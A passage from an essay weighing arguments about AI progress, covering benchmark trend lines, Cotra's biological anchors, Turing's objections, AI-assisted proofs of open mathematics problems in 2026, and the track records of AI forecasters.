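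*General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* argues that people who build benchmarks choose tasks with the current models in mind, so METR's measure and Epoch AI's index may share a distortion. If they do, a speedup in both in the same year is weaker evidence of faster AI progress than it looks.

It is also hard to tell whether a trend line has bent. A commenter on *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* pointed out that a line with a bend always fits past data at least as well as a straight one, because it is more flexible. A better test is to fit each curve to early data and see how well it predicts later data. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) did this with eight kinds of curve and four measures of ability. It found that progress had sped up on three of the measures, including METR's. The best description was one straight line for ordinary models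 and a line two to three times as steep for reasoning models, but several other accelerating curves did about as well, so Epoch AI declined to name a growth rate. Optimists who pick the most dramatic of these curves have the same problem as skeptics who predict an S-curve, because the data so far don't settle which curve is right.

Progress on the fourth measure, WeirdML, hadn't sped up. WeirdML gives models no tools and five attempts to submit working code, and companies haven't trained models for those conditions. The other three measures are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. The acceleration may not extend much beyond those fields.

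One speed-up also does not imply another. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* suggested that companies were rapidly raising their spending on reinforcement learning to match pretraining, and that the boost would end once it caught up, leaving the long-run trend less than a year ahead of where it would otherwise have been.

That dispute became more pressing in November 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the gain to AI doing AI research, Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. He adds that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves without people, less than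 a year away. Outsiders can't examine the case properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

The blogger nostalgebraist had a simpler explanation. OpenAI's and Anthropic's progress each roughly doubled in speed once, OpenAI's in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's in late 2025. Anthropic may just have got the same benefit later, in which case there's no reason to expect its trend line to keep steepening.

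The harshest criticism concerns what the line says about ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with figures that OpenAI and Google have released on tasks their own staff give to AI. For September 2026 the extrapolation gave 26.7 hours at an 80% success rate, which was 133 times OpenAI's internal estimate. That puts OpenAI's figure at about 12 minutes. (Naam found an even wider gap for the original scenario in *AI 2027*, a 2025 forecast of very rapid progress.)

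Naam is right that a time horizon measured on tidy, checkable tasks doesn't transfer to messy ones, much as SWE-bench scores didn't show whether maintainers would accept the code. But the 26.7 hours is an estimate from other benchmarks, not a METR measurement, and some of the tasks that staff hand over may be impossible for anyone. His claim that real-world ability is also growing far more slowly than forecast relies on OpenAI's figures from June to October, and four months of data is a weak basis for extrapolating in either direction.

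### Cotra's biological anchors

In 2020 Cotra, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, wrote a far more elaborate extrapolation. Her report, usually called "biological anchors" or "bio anchors", tried to date transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. It worked in four steps:

1. Estimate how much computation it would take to train such a system with 2020's methods, using biology as a guide. A low estimate was the computation a human brain does while growing up. A very high one was all the computation done by the nervous systems of our evolutionary ancestors.
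2. Project how much computation the largest project could buy each year, as chips got cheaper and budgets grew.
3. Project how fast better algorithms would reduce the amount needed.
4. Find the year in which the largest project could afford enough.

Cotra gave each anchor a weight and arrived at a median of about 2050. Two years later she moved it to about 2040.

In 2026 Astral Codex Ten reviewed the report and blamed the third step. Cotra had assumed that better algorithms would halve the computation needed every two to three years. She had rounded down the rate of progress found in the only study then available, by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI, which measured a halving every 16 months for programs that classify images. Even the unrounded rate was too slow, since Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* later estimated a halving about every eight months. Over six years,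 a halving every two and a half years cuts the computation needed about fivefold, one every 16 months about 23-fold, and one every eight months 512-fold.

The assumed rate of algorithmic progress can change a forecast by years. Suppose that transformative AI needs a million times as much effective computation as the largest project has, which is about 20 doublings, and that cheaper chips and bigger budgets supply one doubling a year. If better algorithms also halve the computation required every two and a half years, transformative AI is about 14 years away. If they do so every eight months, it is eight years away.

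Experts still disagree about the true rate of algorithmic progress. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the public recipes and data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. The combined gain is about 44-fold, which means the compute needed halved every 13 months. This is slower than Epoch AI's estimate but much faster than Cotra's. The results also suggest that most of what people call algorithmic progress in pretraining is progress in choosing and cleaning text.

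A participant in an Astral Codex Ten discussion doubted that one bad number fully explained Cotra's forecast. They suggested that she might have unconsciously steered towards a respectable-sounding answer, and would have adjusted something else if she had used a faster rate of algorithmic progress. When she shortened her timelines in 2022, she made about five changes, and none was simply a higher figure for algorithmic progress, so she had other choices to make in 2020. A reply said that she had little freedom over the most important parameter because only one study existed, and that nearly everything else in the report had held up.

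Cotra's method was reasonable, and she stated her assumptions openly enough for others to find the faulty one six years later. But her inference relied heavily on a single study of a different kind of program. Her median date for transformative AI is still in the future, and an earlier arrival wouldn't refute her forecast, because the report also gave some probability to much earlier years.

Simpler models have since appeared, including one with eight parameters that Thomas Kwa published in METR's *Notes* in February 2026. It predicts that AI will do 99% of AI research and development by about 2032.

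## Arguments from what machines can never do or must eventually do

Some arguments about AI start from what a machine is rather than from demos, scores or graphs. Sceptics who argue this way say that a machine of a certain kind can never do some particular thing. Optimists say that no law of nature forbids it, so machines will eventually do it. The sceptics' claim is riskier because a single counterexample would refute it, whereas the optimists' claim has no deadline, so it can't be refuted by the passage of time.

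### Turing's list

Turing (1950) answered nine objections to the idea of a thinking machine, including a group he called "arguments from various disabilities". In these, the speaker accepts everything machines can do so far but claims that no machine will ever do X. Turing's examples of X included having a sense of humour, falling in love, enjoying strawberries and cream, learning from experience, using words properly and doing something really new.

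People seldom gave reasons for claiming that a machine could never do X. Turing guessed that they were generalising, mostly unconsciously, from the machines they had met, which were ugly, did one job each and could store almost nothing. He compared them to English children who decide that everybody speaks English and that it's silly to learn French. Their reasoning assumes that future machines will resemble past ones in the relevant respects, and such a narrow sample was weak evidence for that. Machines have since learned from experience, and most people would say that chatbots use words properly. Falling in love is harder to judge, because people haven't agreed on what would count as a machine doing it. Turing suspected that many of these claims were really about consciousness, and that critics who were shown a machine doing X and told how it worked would find the method too "base" to count.

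Turing devoted a section to Ada Lovelace's objection. Writing in the 1840s about the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage had designed but never built, she said it had "no pretensions to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to do. Turing agreed with the physicist Douglas Hartree that nothing she knew of the Engine gave her a reason to credit it with originality, but this is much weaker than showing that no machine could be original.

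The later version, that a machine can "never do anything really new", rests on a different weak assumption, that people who give a machine its orders know what will follow from them. Turing called this a fallacy that philosophers and mathematicians are especially prone to, since knowing a fact doesn't mean seeing all its consequences. He admitted that his own machines often surprised him, partly because he did his calculations in a hurry. He also expected that anyone who taught a learning machine would be largely ignorant of what went on inside it. This fits today's language models well, since engineers write the training procedure but nobody writes the billions of numbers it produces.

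Only one objection on the list had a theorem behind it. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent, powerful enough system of logic contains statements that it can neither prove nor disprove. Turing later showed something similar for computers, each of which must answer some questions wrongly or not at all. People argued that human minds don't share this limitation, but Turing replied that they had only asserted this. Without support for that claim, the argument doesn't separate people from machines. The theorems also don't show that any particular famous problem is beyond machines.

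### "It only predicts the next word"

Lovelace's objection came back when language models did. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues supplied the slogan in their 2021 paper "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots". Much of the paper was about other matters, such as the energy that large models use and the prejudices in the text they learn from. But it also described a language model as "haphazardly stitching together" pieces of language from its training data without any reference to meaning. As people usually repeat it, the argument runs:

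1. Developers train the model to predict the next token and nothing else.
2. A system trained only for that learns only which tokens tend to follow which.
3. So it can't reason or understand.

The second step is the weak one. A training goal determines which outputs count as good, but not what a system must learn to produce them. Natural selection favoured only animals that left descendants, yet it produced animals that can do algebra. Suppose the training text includes some products of ten-digit numbers. There are about 80 billion billion pairs of such numbers, so no text could list more than a tiny fraction of them, and a model that reliably gave the right answer for new pairs would have to be multiplying in some form. A given model may still fail to learn this, as models did for years.

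A small experiment shows how to test this. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a model only to predict the next move in the board game Othello, using lists of moves, with no rules and no picture of the board. They could still work out from the numbers inside the model which squares held which pieces. When they altered those numbers, the model's predictions changed to match the altered board, so it had learned about the board by predicting moves.

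Some optimists make the opposite mistake of arguing that a good text predictor must understand the world because perfect prediction would require understanding the world that produced the text. No model predicts perfectly. By OpenAI's measure, even the model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics typically gave the correct next token in the code used to test it a probability of about 47%, which leaves plenty of room for shortcuts that don't require understanding.

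The first premise is also out of date. Since 2024, developers have relied heavily on reinforcement learning to train their leading models, which rewards right answers rather than likely words. "It only predicts the next word" is still a fair description of how a model writes, one token at a time, much as a novelist types one letter at a time. But the argument never proved that models can't reason, because that conclusion doesn't follow even if the description of the training is correct. Whether models understand what they write remains untested because there is no agreed test.

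### "Brains are physical, so machines can match them"

The optimist's favourite argument from principle needs at least four premises:

1. Human abilities come from physical processes in the brain.
2. A computer could reproduce the parts of those processes that matter, or get the same results in another way.
3. People will find out how.
4. They will do so soon enough to matter to the discussion.

Most scientists accept the first. For the second, Turing pointed out that a digital computer with enough storage and speed can imitate any machine that moves between distinct states. The nervous system varies smoothly, so it isn't such a machine, but he thought this made no practical difference. An analogue machine asked for the value of pi might give a slightly different answer each time. A digital computer could imitate it by choosing at random among 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16, with 3.14 the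 most likely, and an observer would struggle to tell the two machines apart.

The argument is strongest there, but it supports only the claim that a machine could match a brain, not the third and fourth premises. Turing suggested that the mind might be like an onion, from which people peel one mechanical function after another until they find nothing in the middle. He admitted that such analogies weren't convincing arguments and called them "recitations tending to produce belief".

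In 1950 Turing predicted that in about fifty years a computer with a storage capacity of about a billion binary digits would play his imitation game well enough that an average questioner would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine after five minutes. He estimated that sixty people, each writing 1,000 digits of program a day as he did, could write that much in fifty years if they discarded nothing. Storage of that size was cheap by 2000, but no program could play the game that well. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran five-minute conversations in which questioners took GPT-4.5, told to play a particular character, for the human 73% of the time. Turing was right that machines would learn to play the game but wrong about the date. He also suspected that writing the program by hand would be too slow, and proposed building something like a child's mind and teaching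 it, which is closer to what worked.

The argument that "no known barrier exists" has the same weakness. The absence of a known barrier is good evidence only if people have looked hard in the right places and would have recognised one. Many things also take centuries even when no barrier exists. Nothing in physics forbade steel bridges in ancient Rome, for example. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy add that a generation ago people would have called much of today's AI impossible. That is true, but people are more likely to remember "impossible" inventions that arrived than ones that didn't.

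### The data ceiling

"It would be odd if progress stopped at human level" is a better argument than these, because it starts from a trend. The AI risk researchers Abram Demski and Tsvi Benson-Tilsen examined it in a 2025 written debate, *Do confident short timelines make sense?* Demski gave about even odds that AI that rapidly improves itself without limit would exist by 2029. He rated GPT-1, from 2018, as writing at roughly elementary-school level, GPT-2 at middle-school, GPT-3 at high-school, GPT-4 at undergraduate and Claude 3 Opus, from 2024, at graduate-school level. He said it would be an "odd coincidence" if progress stopped right around human level.

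Benson-Tilsen replied that this would not be odd, because the models learn from data that people produced and so might well stall somewhere within the human range. Demski called this a good and important point and conceded that it invalidated his argument as he had written it. He had implicitly assumed that human level is a point on the scale like any other, which may not be true for a system that learns by copying people.

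Training a model on human text does not by itself cap it at human level, though sceptics often argue that it does. As Demski put it, copying is limited to whatever people can generate a lot of data for by any means. Someone can quickly multiply two large primes and write "this number has these factors", and a model that learned to predict such lines could factor numbers that the writer couldn't. A model can also combine the knowledge of thousands of specialists who haven't read each other's work.

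The larger weakness is that companies had stopped relying on copying alone. Demski described two changes. With ChatGPT in 2022, they added training on people's ratings of answers, which moves the limit from what people can write to what they can recognise as good. With o1 in 2024, they added training on tasks where a computer can check the answer. If a model solves a hard problem once in 50 attempts, it will succeed about four times in 200. The checking program identifies those successes, the developers train the model on the reasoning that led to them, and its success rate rises. No person needs to know the solution. Chess programs that train by playing against themselves have passed human players in much the same way, and Benson-Tilsen had exempted them from his objection.

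Benson-Tilsen was not persuaded. He argued that machines lack the ability to come up with ideas they didn't copy, and that training data can't teach it because people rarely record how they get ideas. Mathematicians publish the finished proof and leave out nearly all the false starts. Demski agreed that the models of the time were poor at novel work. When he asked for a proof of a new theorem, he would typically get a plausible argument that somewhere assumed what it was meant to prove, and newer versions made the mistake harder to find. But he cited an experiment in which a model saw only the inputs and outputs of an unnamed computer function and could sometimes write out the function's code. Benson-Tilsen thought this showed only that a model could attach a name to a concept it already had.

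Both men also had to justify their dates. Benson-Tilsen asked what justified the step from "AI does more and more tasks" to "AI will soon do truly creative ones", and complained that people who expect AI to arrive soon never spell it out. He thought general intelligence probably needs several ideas that nobody has had yet, and said that silicon doesn't contain them by default, just as piles of steel aren't bridges. So he spread his forecast over a long period, and gave less than a 4% chance that the leading companies' current work would lead to general AI by 2030. But if nobody knows how many ideas are missing, some of the probability belongs in the early years too, so this uncertainty is a better reason to doubt a confident early date than to expect a late one.

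Demski replied that researchers can keep trying to find the missing ideas. Another participant had compared his optimism to a game of whack-a-mole, in which he proposed a fix for each flaw in language models while more flaws remained hidden. Demski accepted the comparison and said that researchers who are only making AI more capable have unlimited turns. That is a decent reason to expect success eventually, but his case for the next few years depended on exponential growth in spending on computing, which he doubted could continue past 2030.

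Benson-Tilsen's point about false starts has since weakened. A model that trains on checkable answers makes millions of its own false starts and learns from the attempts that succeed. Open problems in mathematics could test whether that is enough to produce something new, because their proofs can't have been in the training data and a computer can check them.

### Mathematics, 2025 to 2026

In 2025 the evidence on whether models could produce new results was mixed at best. Models won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, but every olympiad problem has a known solution. The Erdős results announced that autumn turned out to be existing solutions found by searching the literature. People were still slowly solving the open problems. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) counts 111 Erdős problems that changed from "open" to "solved" between January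 2024 and August 2025, some of them because somebody had found an old solution.

The caution lasted well into 2026. Epoch AI tests AI on a list of unsolved problems, and a Metaculus question about how many of them AI would have solved by 1 May 2026 resolved at "1 or fewer". Epoch AI counts a solution only if its core ideas unambiguously came from the AI. It refused to count one because a co-author said it would be practically impossible to separate the human reasoning from the machine's. By August, according to Understanding AI, AI had solved three of the 50 problems, mostly less interesting ones.

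By then, Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, OpenAI had announced new results on ten open problems. An unreleased version of its Astra model had found them for about $2,000 worth of tokens. Understanding AI guessed that the company had succeeded with at most 1 to 5% of the problems it tried. It was sound to argue that summer that AI was solving problems that happened to suit it.

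On 6 October OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) went through the collection that week in *On mass-produced math*. OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems, and each result took an average of about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing. OpenAI claimed full solutions to 63% of the 372 problems, or about 234, and special cases of another 27%. The full solutions covered about 6% of the problems posed, which was close to the August guess, so the difference was the scale of the attempt. A complete Lean proof accompanied 42% of the results. By then OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for new mathematics.

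One result made progress on the Riemann hypothesis itself. The positions of the zeta function's zeros, the points where it equals zero, govern how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The relevant zeros all lie in a vertical strip, and the hypothesis is that every one of them is on the strip's centre line. Until October, mathematicians could rule out zeros only in slivers at the edges that get thinner farther along the strip. OpenAI's model proved that there are none in the outer eighth on either side, and Lean verified the proof.

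Leech and colleagues also asked how original it was. They found a new sieve (a method for counting primes by filtering out other numbers), but the paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods work together. Other results also drew on existing methods. The mathematician Roman Sauer, in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), recalled the old remark that mathematicians have only a few tricks, which they use again and again. His own favourite, which uses an object from one field to study shapes in another, appeared in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that he thought could hardly be further apart. He called the solutions "deeply creative".

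A sceptic can still say that the machine recombines known ideas. Turing answered this in 1950 by asking who could be certain that his own original work had not grown from a seed his teachers planted. Most published mathematics also uses old tricks in unexpected places, so by the sceptic's standard it wouldn't be new either.

The full proof of the Riemann hypothesis came six weeks later. In an account quoted by Mowshowitz, Levent Alpöge credits both himself and Claude. Alpöge planned to combine two ideas that worked in a simplified setting, and he steered Claude to the real problem that matched it. Then Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". One step required repeating a construction, and Claude proposed repeating it as many times as the square root of the range of numbers under study, which Alpöge expected to astonish other mathematicians. Because Alpöge guided Claude, the proof is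 weaker evidence than OpenAI's October results of what a model can do with little guidance, but stronger evidence of how far a model can go.

Neither could have succeeded with fluent nonsense. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) lists four checks on the Riemann proof. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, which is part of Lean's standard mathematical library. Dozens of people ran the code without errors. Two separate tools confirmed that the theorem it proves is that same statement, and several independently written programs checked every step. Some critics reply that a proof nobody can follow isn't a real proof, but that is a dispute about what counts as success. The Riemann hypothesis is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, and in 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for a solution to each.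 Mathematicians had solved only one by the start of 2026. *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (Pagel, 2026) reports that Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a solution to another in the same month, also with the help of AI.

Famous successes make a biased sample, so a count from a fixed list is more informative. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, December 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in the previous six months, more than in 1992 to 2025 combined. The earlier record for a single year was four. AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* estimated from data up to 2020 that half of all notable conjectures remain unsolved after about 100 years. At that rate, about one problem in a list of 100 would be resolved every year and a half. The two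 lists differ, and AI Impacts warns of biases in its own, but no plausible correction would close a gap that large.

Another objection was that AI mainly finds counterexamples. A single number can refute a claim about all numbers, and a long search might find one without much insight. djbinder found no evidence that AI's results are mainly counterexamples. Among the 300 most-mentioned problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results and a quarter of people's results over the past decade. In OpenAI's October release they made up 21%.

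These results refute the claim that machines can never do anything really new, unless "new" is defined so strictly that human mathematicians fail too. They also refute the data ceiling as a general law, at least where a computer can check the answers. Benson-Tilsen's narrower claim, that present methods won't produce the deep new concepts that general intelligence needs, is still open. He could fairly answer with a point from the debate, that when a machine does something people thought required general intelligence, one lesson is that the task required less of it than they thought.

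### What forecasters had expected

Few people expected this. In August and September 2025, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel asked 277 experts, including computer scientists, economists and people in the industry, about the Millennium Prize Problems (LEAP, 2025). The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. Victoria Bazir's summary of the same forecasts gives 20% by 2030, which is about 5% by November 2026 if the probability is spread evenly. Metaculus forecasters gave 38% in late 2025 on a different question, *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?*

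One surprise doesn't show that a 5% forecast was unreasonable, since events given a 5% chance should happen about one time in twenty. Forecasters in 2025 could point to a long record of slow progress, and no AI had yet settled a major open problem. The 2026 forecasts are harder to defend. In July the Metaculus estimate for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis was still in the 2040s, and it stood at 2035 even after OpenAI had cleared a quarter of the strip in early October. Mowshowitz points out that many forecasters don't update their forecasts, so the real expectation was probably somewhat earlier. Claude did no better when asked about the chance of a proof within a 40-day window, answering 0.05% and calling anything above 0.5% badly miscalibrated.

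Some people then overcorrected. Betting markets had put the chance that somebody would settle P versus NP, another Millennium Prize Problem, before 2028 at 5%. Within about a week, that rose to more than 50%. Mowshowitz thought 5% had been too low but called the jump an overreaction. The Riemann proof is strong evidence about what AI can do in mathematics, but it doesn't show how hard a different problem is.

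### What the proofs leave open

In nearly all of this work, people chose the problems. Anderson (2026), in *Mathematics in the Dark Forest*, describes with some distaste the new way of doing research, in which someone finds an open problem that a respected mathematician liked enough to write down, pastes it into a chatbot with a few words of encouragement, and waits an hour or two. The mathematician who wrote the problem down had already judged it worth solving.

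The mathematician Terence Tao (2026) worries that good mathematical problems could run out, much as a country surrounded by ocean can run short of drinking water. Anyone can ask for the 10^10^10th digit of pi, but the answer would teach nobody anything. Work on a good problem leads to further insights, and a computer can't check for that the way it checks a proof. In the nearest test so far, METR asked models to design new evaluations, and they produced nothing useful. But nobody has put nearly as much effort into training models to pose mathematical questions as into training them to answer them, so the claim that machines will never pose good ones would be another generalization from existing machines.

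Using the answers is also still largely up to people. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) wrote that he knew of no direct practical use for any of October's results. But he had no doubt that mathematicians who understood the ideas in all 372 papers could do new things with them, and he took this as a reason to keep human understanding at the centre.

Models also learn from far more examples than people do. The BabyLM Challenge, a research competition, limits entrants to 100 million words of training text, about what a child encounters by the early teens. Demski was impressed that small models trained this way could match GPT-2. Benson-Tilsen answered, correctly, that children do much better. But children also see and touch things, and evolution gave their brains a head start, so a word count understates how much they learn from. The proofs of 2026 don't show whether models learn quickly,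 since a model that has read nearly everything can solve a new problem without being a quick learner.

The methods behind the proofs transfer least easily to physical skills. Yudkowsky expects them to make AI very good at anything one can definitely test. A model can attempt a proof 200 times in parallel, and a computer can check every attempt immediately. A robot needs hours to try loading a dishwasher 200 times, and it may break plates. Simulations speed this up, but they leave out much of what makes real kitchens and roads difficult. In the summer of 2026, Waymo's cars in California still needed a person's help about once every 200 miles.

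## Arguments from past predictions and expert authority

Arguments about AI progress often shift from the technology to the people who forecast it. For example, people now often cite the forecasters who expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in the 2030s to show how badly people predict AI. Sceptics say that AI has been twenty years away for sixty years, and optimists answer that the sceptics have been wrong every time. Both sides also claim that experts agree with them when they can quote a sympathetic professor or chief executive.

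Relying on a forecaster's record instead of on evidence about AI can be reasonable. Most people trust weather forecasts without understanding the physics because meteorologists make thousands of predictions and everyone sees how they turn out. Few AI forecasters have a record like that, and the existing records depend heavily on who compiled them.

### Twenty years away for sixty years

Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who wrote some of the first AI programs, announced in a 1957 speech that there were "now in the world machines that think, that learn, and that create" (quoted in Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived*, 2020). They also expected a computer to be world chess champion within ten years. Deep Blue beat the champion in 1997, thirty years after that deadline.

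The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), a website that collects failed forecasts, quotes several more. In 1965 Simon wrote that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work a man can do". In 1970 Marvin Minsky, a co-founder of MIT's AI laboratory, predicted that a machine would have the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. Darrach (1970), who interviewed Minsky for *Life* magazine, checked the claim with other researchers. All agreed that such a machine was coming, but many thought Minsky's prediction wishful and said "give us 15 years", which also proved too short.

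Simon and Minsky had a few programs that proved simple theorems or solved puzzles, and they assumed that the rest of intelligence would follow. This was a weak inference, known as the first-step fallacy. Open Philanthropy (2016) adds that some researchers were optimistic early on because they thought it might be fairly easy to find out how people think, and expected to do so within a few years.

The "twenty years" in the sceptics' slogan has some basis. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, collected 95 dated predictions of when AI would arrive, and the most common answer was 15 to 25 years away. They also found that experts' predictions looked just like everybody else's, which people have since cited as proof that AI researchers have no special insight into the future of their field. But Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced that finding to a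 spreadsheet mistake, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed and gave up the result.

### What an old miss is evidence of

A sceptic who uses the slogan assumes that today's forecasters are doing what Simon did, and some are. Anyone who sees one astonishing program and concludes that general intelligence must be close is repeating his mistake, and his failed prediction is a good reason to distrust them. It is much weaker evidence against a forecast based on years of measurements, which Simon did not have.

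The forecast dates have also stopped moving later. A date that is always twenty years away moves a year later every year, but Cotra's median date for transformative AI moved earlier, from 2050 when she published it in 2020 to 2040 when she revised it in 2022.

An unbroken run of failures is also weaker evidence than it sounds when the event can happen only once. Every announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis failed, including one by the eminent mathematician Michael Atiyah in 2018, until a correct one came out in November 2026. If human-level AI ever arrives, the record of past forecasts will likewise show only failures the day before.

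The long wait does count for something, and an old formula, Laplace's rule of succession, gives a rough idea of how much. If something has not happened in n years, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it will not happen in the next m years either is

(n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

After 60 years without success, the formula gives a 61/81, or 75%, chance of no success in the next 20. The past record alone therefore leaves about a one-in-four chance of success in that time, which is far too high to justify the slogan's dismissive tone. The formula also treats every year as equally likely to bring success, although 2026 had far better computers and far more AI researchers than 1966.

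Past failed predictions are most useful as a reply to arguments that rely on expert agreement. In 1970 the leading researchers in the field agreed that general intelligence was at most a couple of decades away, and they were all wrong.

### A tournament with scores

Researchers can learn more by asking many people the same questions in advance and waiting to see what happens than by collecting old quotations. The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament did this with 169 people, including experts in AI, climate, nuclear weapons or disease, and "superforecasters", who have outstanding records at predicting political and world events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports on the 38 of 172 questions that had answers by mid-2025.

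Both groups underestimated AI. The table shows how much probability they gave to what actually happened.

| Question | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a broad exam of academic subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long passages | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

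The four mistakes were related because all four questions depended on how fast language models would improve. A forecaster who misjudged that would get all four wrong.

The forecasters overestimated progress in climate technology, so they were not pessimistic about technology in general. Superforecasters predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts predicted $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured about a thirtieth of what superforecasters expected. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public.

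Yet the individual forecasters were less accurate than two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. Taking the median of all the forecasts improved accuracy a lot, but even that did not clearly beat extending the trend. So an expert's judgment added less than people suppose, at least over three years and on questions with a trend to extend.

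### The 2025 survey

The AI Digest surveyed 421 people around the end of 2024 about where AI would be a year later. It recruited them mostly through social media and an AI newsletter, so they were an unusual group. Half expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something as bad as human extinction. Epoch AI compared the group's median forecasts with the results.

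| Measure | At the time | Forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research (expert = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, hacking contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, using a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn |
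| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasts for test scores look impressive, but some respondents made theirs after OpenAI announced its o3 model partway through the survey. The model raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24% and the best SWE-bench score from 55% to about 72%. It is easier to predict that a FrontierMath score will reach 40% within a year when it starts at 24% than when it starts at 2%.

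The respondents did worse on questions that weren't about test results. They underestimated revenue by nearly half, although few groups expected faster progress than they did, and they expected the public to worry three times as much as it did. They gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its own rating of its models' biological and chemical risks to "high", which it did. Epoch AI suspects that the respondents had less data to extrapolate from on these questions.

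Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 scored about the same as those who expected them later, so neither the good benchmark forecasts nor the SWE-bench miss is evidence for or against the 2030 date.

### Grading AI 2027

In April 2025, former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story of how AI might automate its own development and become superintelligent by the end of 2027. They open with an appeal to authority, noting that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) within five years. Three heads of competing companies are a poor sample of expert opinion, but the rest of the scenario doesn't depend on their views because it makes numerical predictions that anyone can check.

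*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project's review of its own scenario, estimated in February 2026 that events were moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, 13 months of the scenario would take 20 months. The best SWE-bench Verified score in mid-2025 was 74.5%, below the predicted 85%, but OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $20 billion, slightly ahead of the scenario's $18 billion.

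That 65% depends on how they took the average. They grouped the predictions into categories and averaged the categories, which gave 58% to 66%. Averaging the 15 separate predictions instead gives 75%, and their median is 84%. These figures are higher because seven of the 15 concerned computing power, which was mostly on schedule. The forecasters preferred the method with the lower result because they thought computing power was not the main thing people want to know about. They also admitted that a graph they published with the scenario contained an error. The length of the coding tasks that AI could do was growing at 66% of the pace on that graph, but slightly faster than their model actually implied.

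In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) graded the scenario again. It puts progress at 70% to 90% of the predicted pace and uses 75% as a working figure. It leaves out some of the old predictions, including those about test scores in mid-2025, so part of the change since February may come from grading a different set. The scenario had China's government bringing the country's AI projects together in mid-2026, which the authors concede doesn't seem to have happened.

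People often misread the forecast in AI 2027. When the scenario came out, 2027 was its authors' most likely single year for AGI, but their medians were later. A year can be more likely than any other even when most of the probability falls after it. Progress at 65% to 75% of the scenario's pace is about what someone with a later median should have expected, and it refutes only the reading of the scenario as a promise.

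Their own forecasts have moved in both directions. They pushed their dates back during 2025. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for AI that can replace a company's programmers forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. Then in November METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues calculated that this put AI's contribution to its own development five months ahead of the scenario. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of such a speed-up by then. If METR's estimate is right, they had underestimated how much AI would speed up its own development, which critics had accused them of exaggerating.

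### Company leaders and the rest

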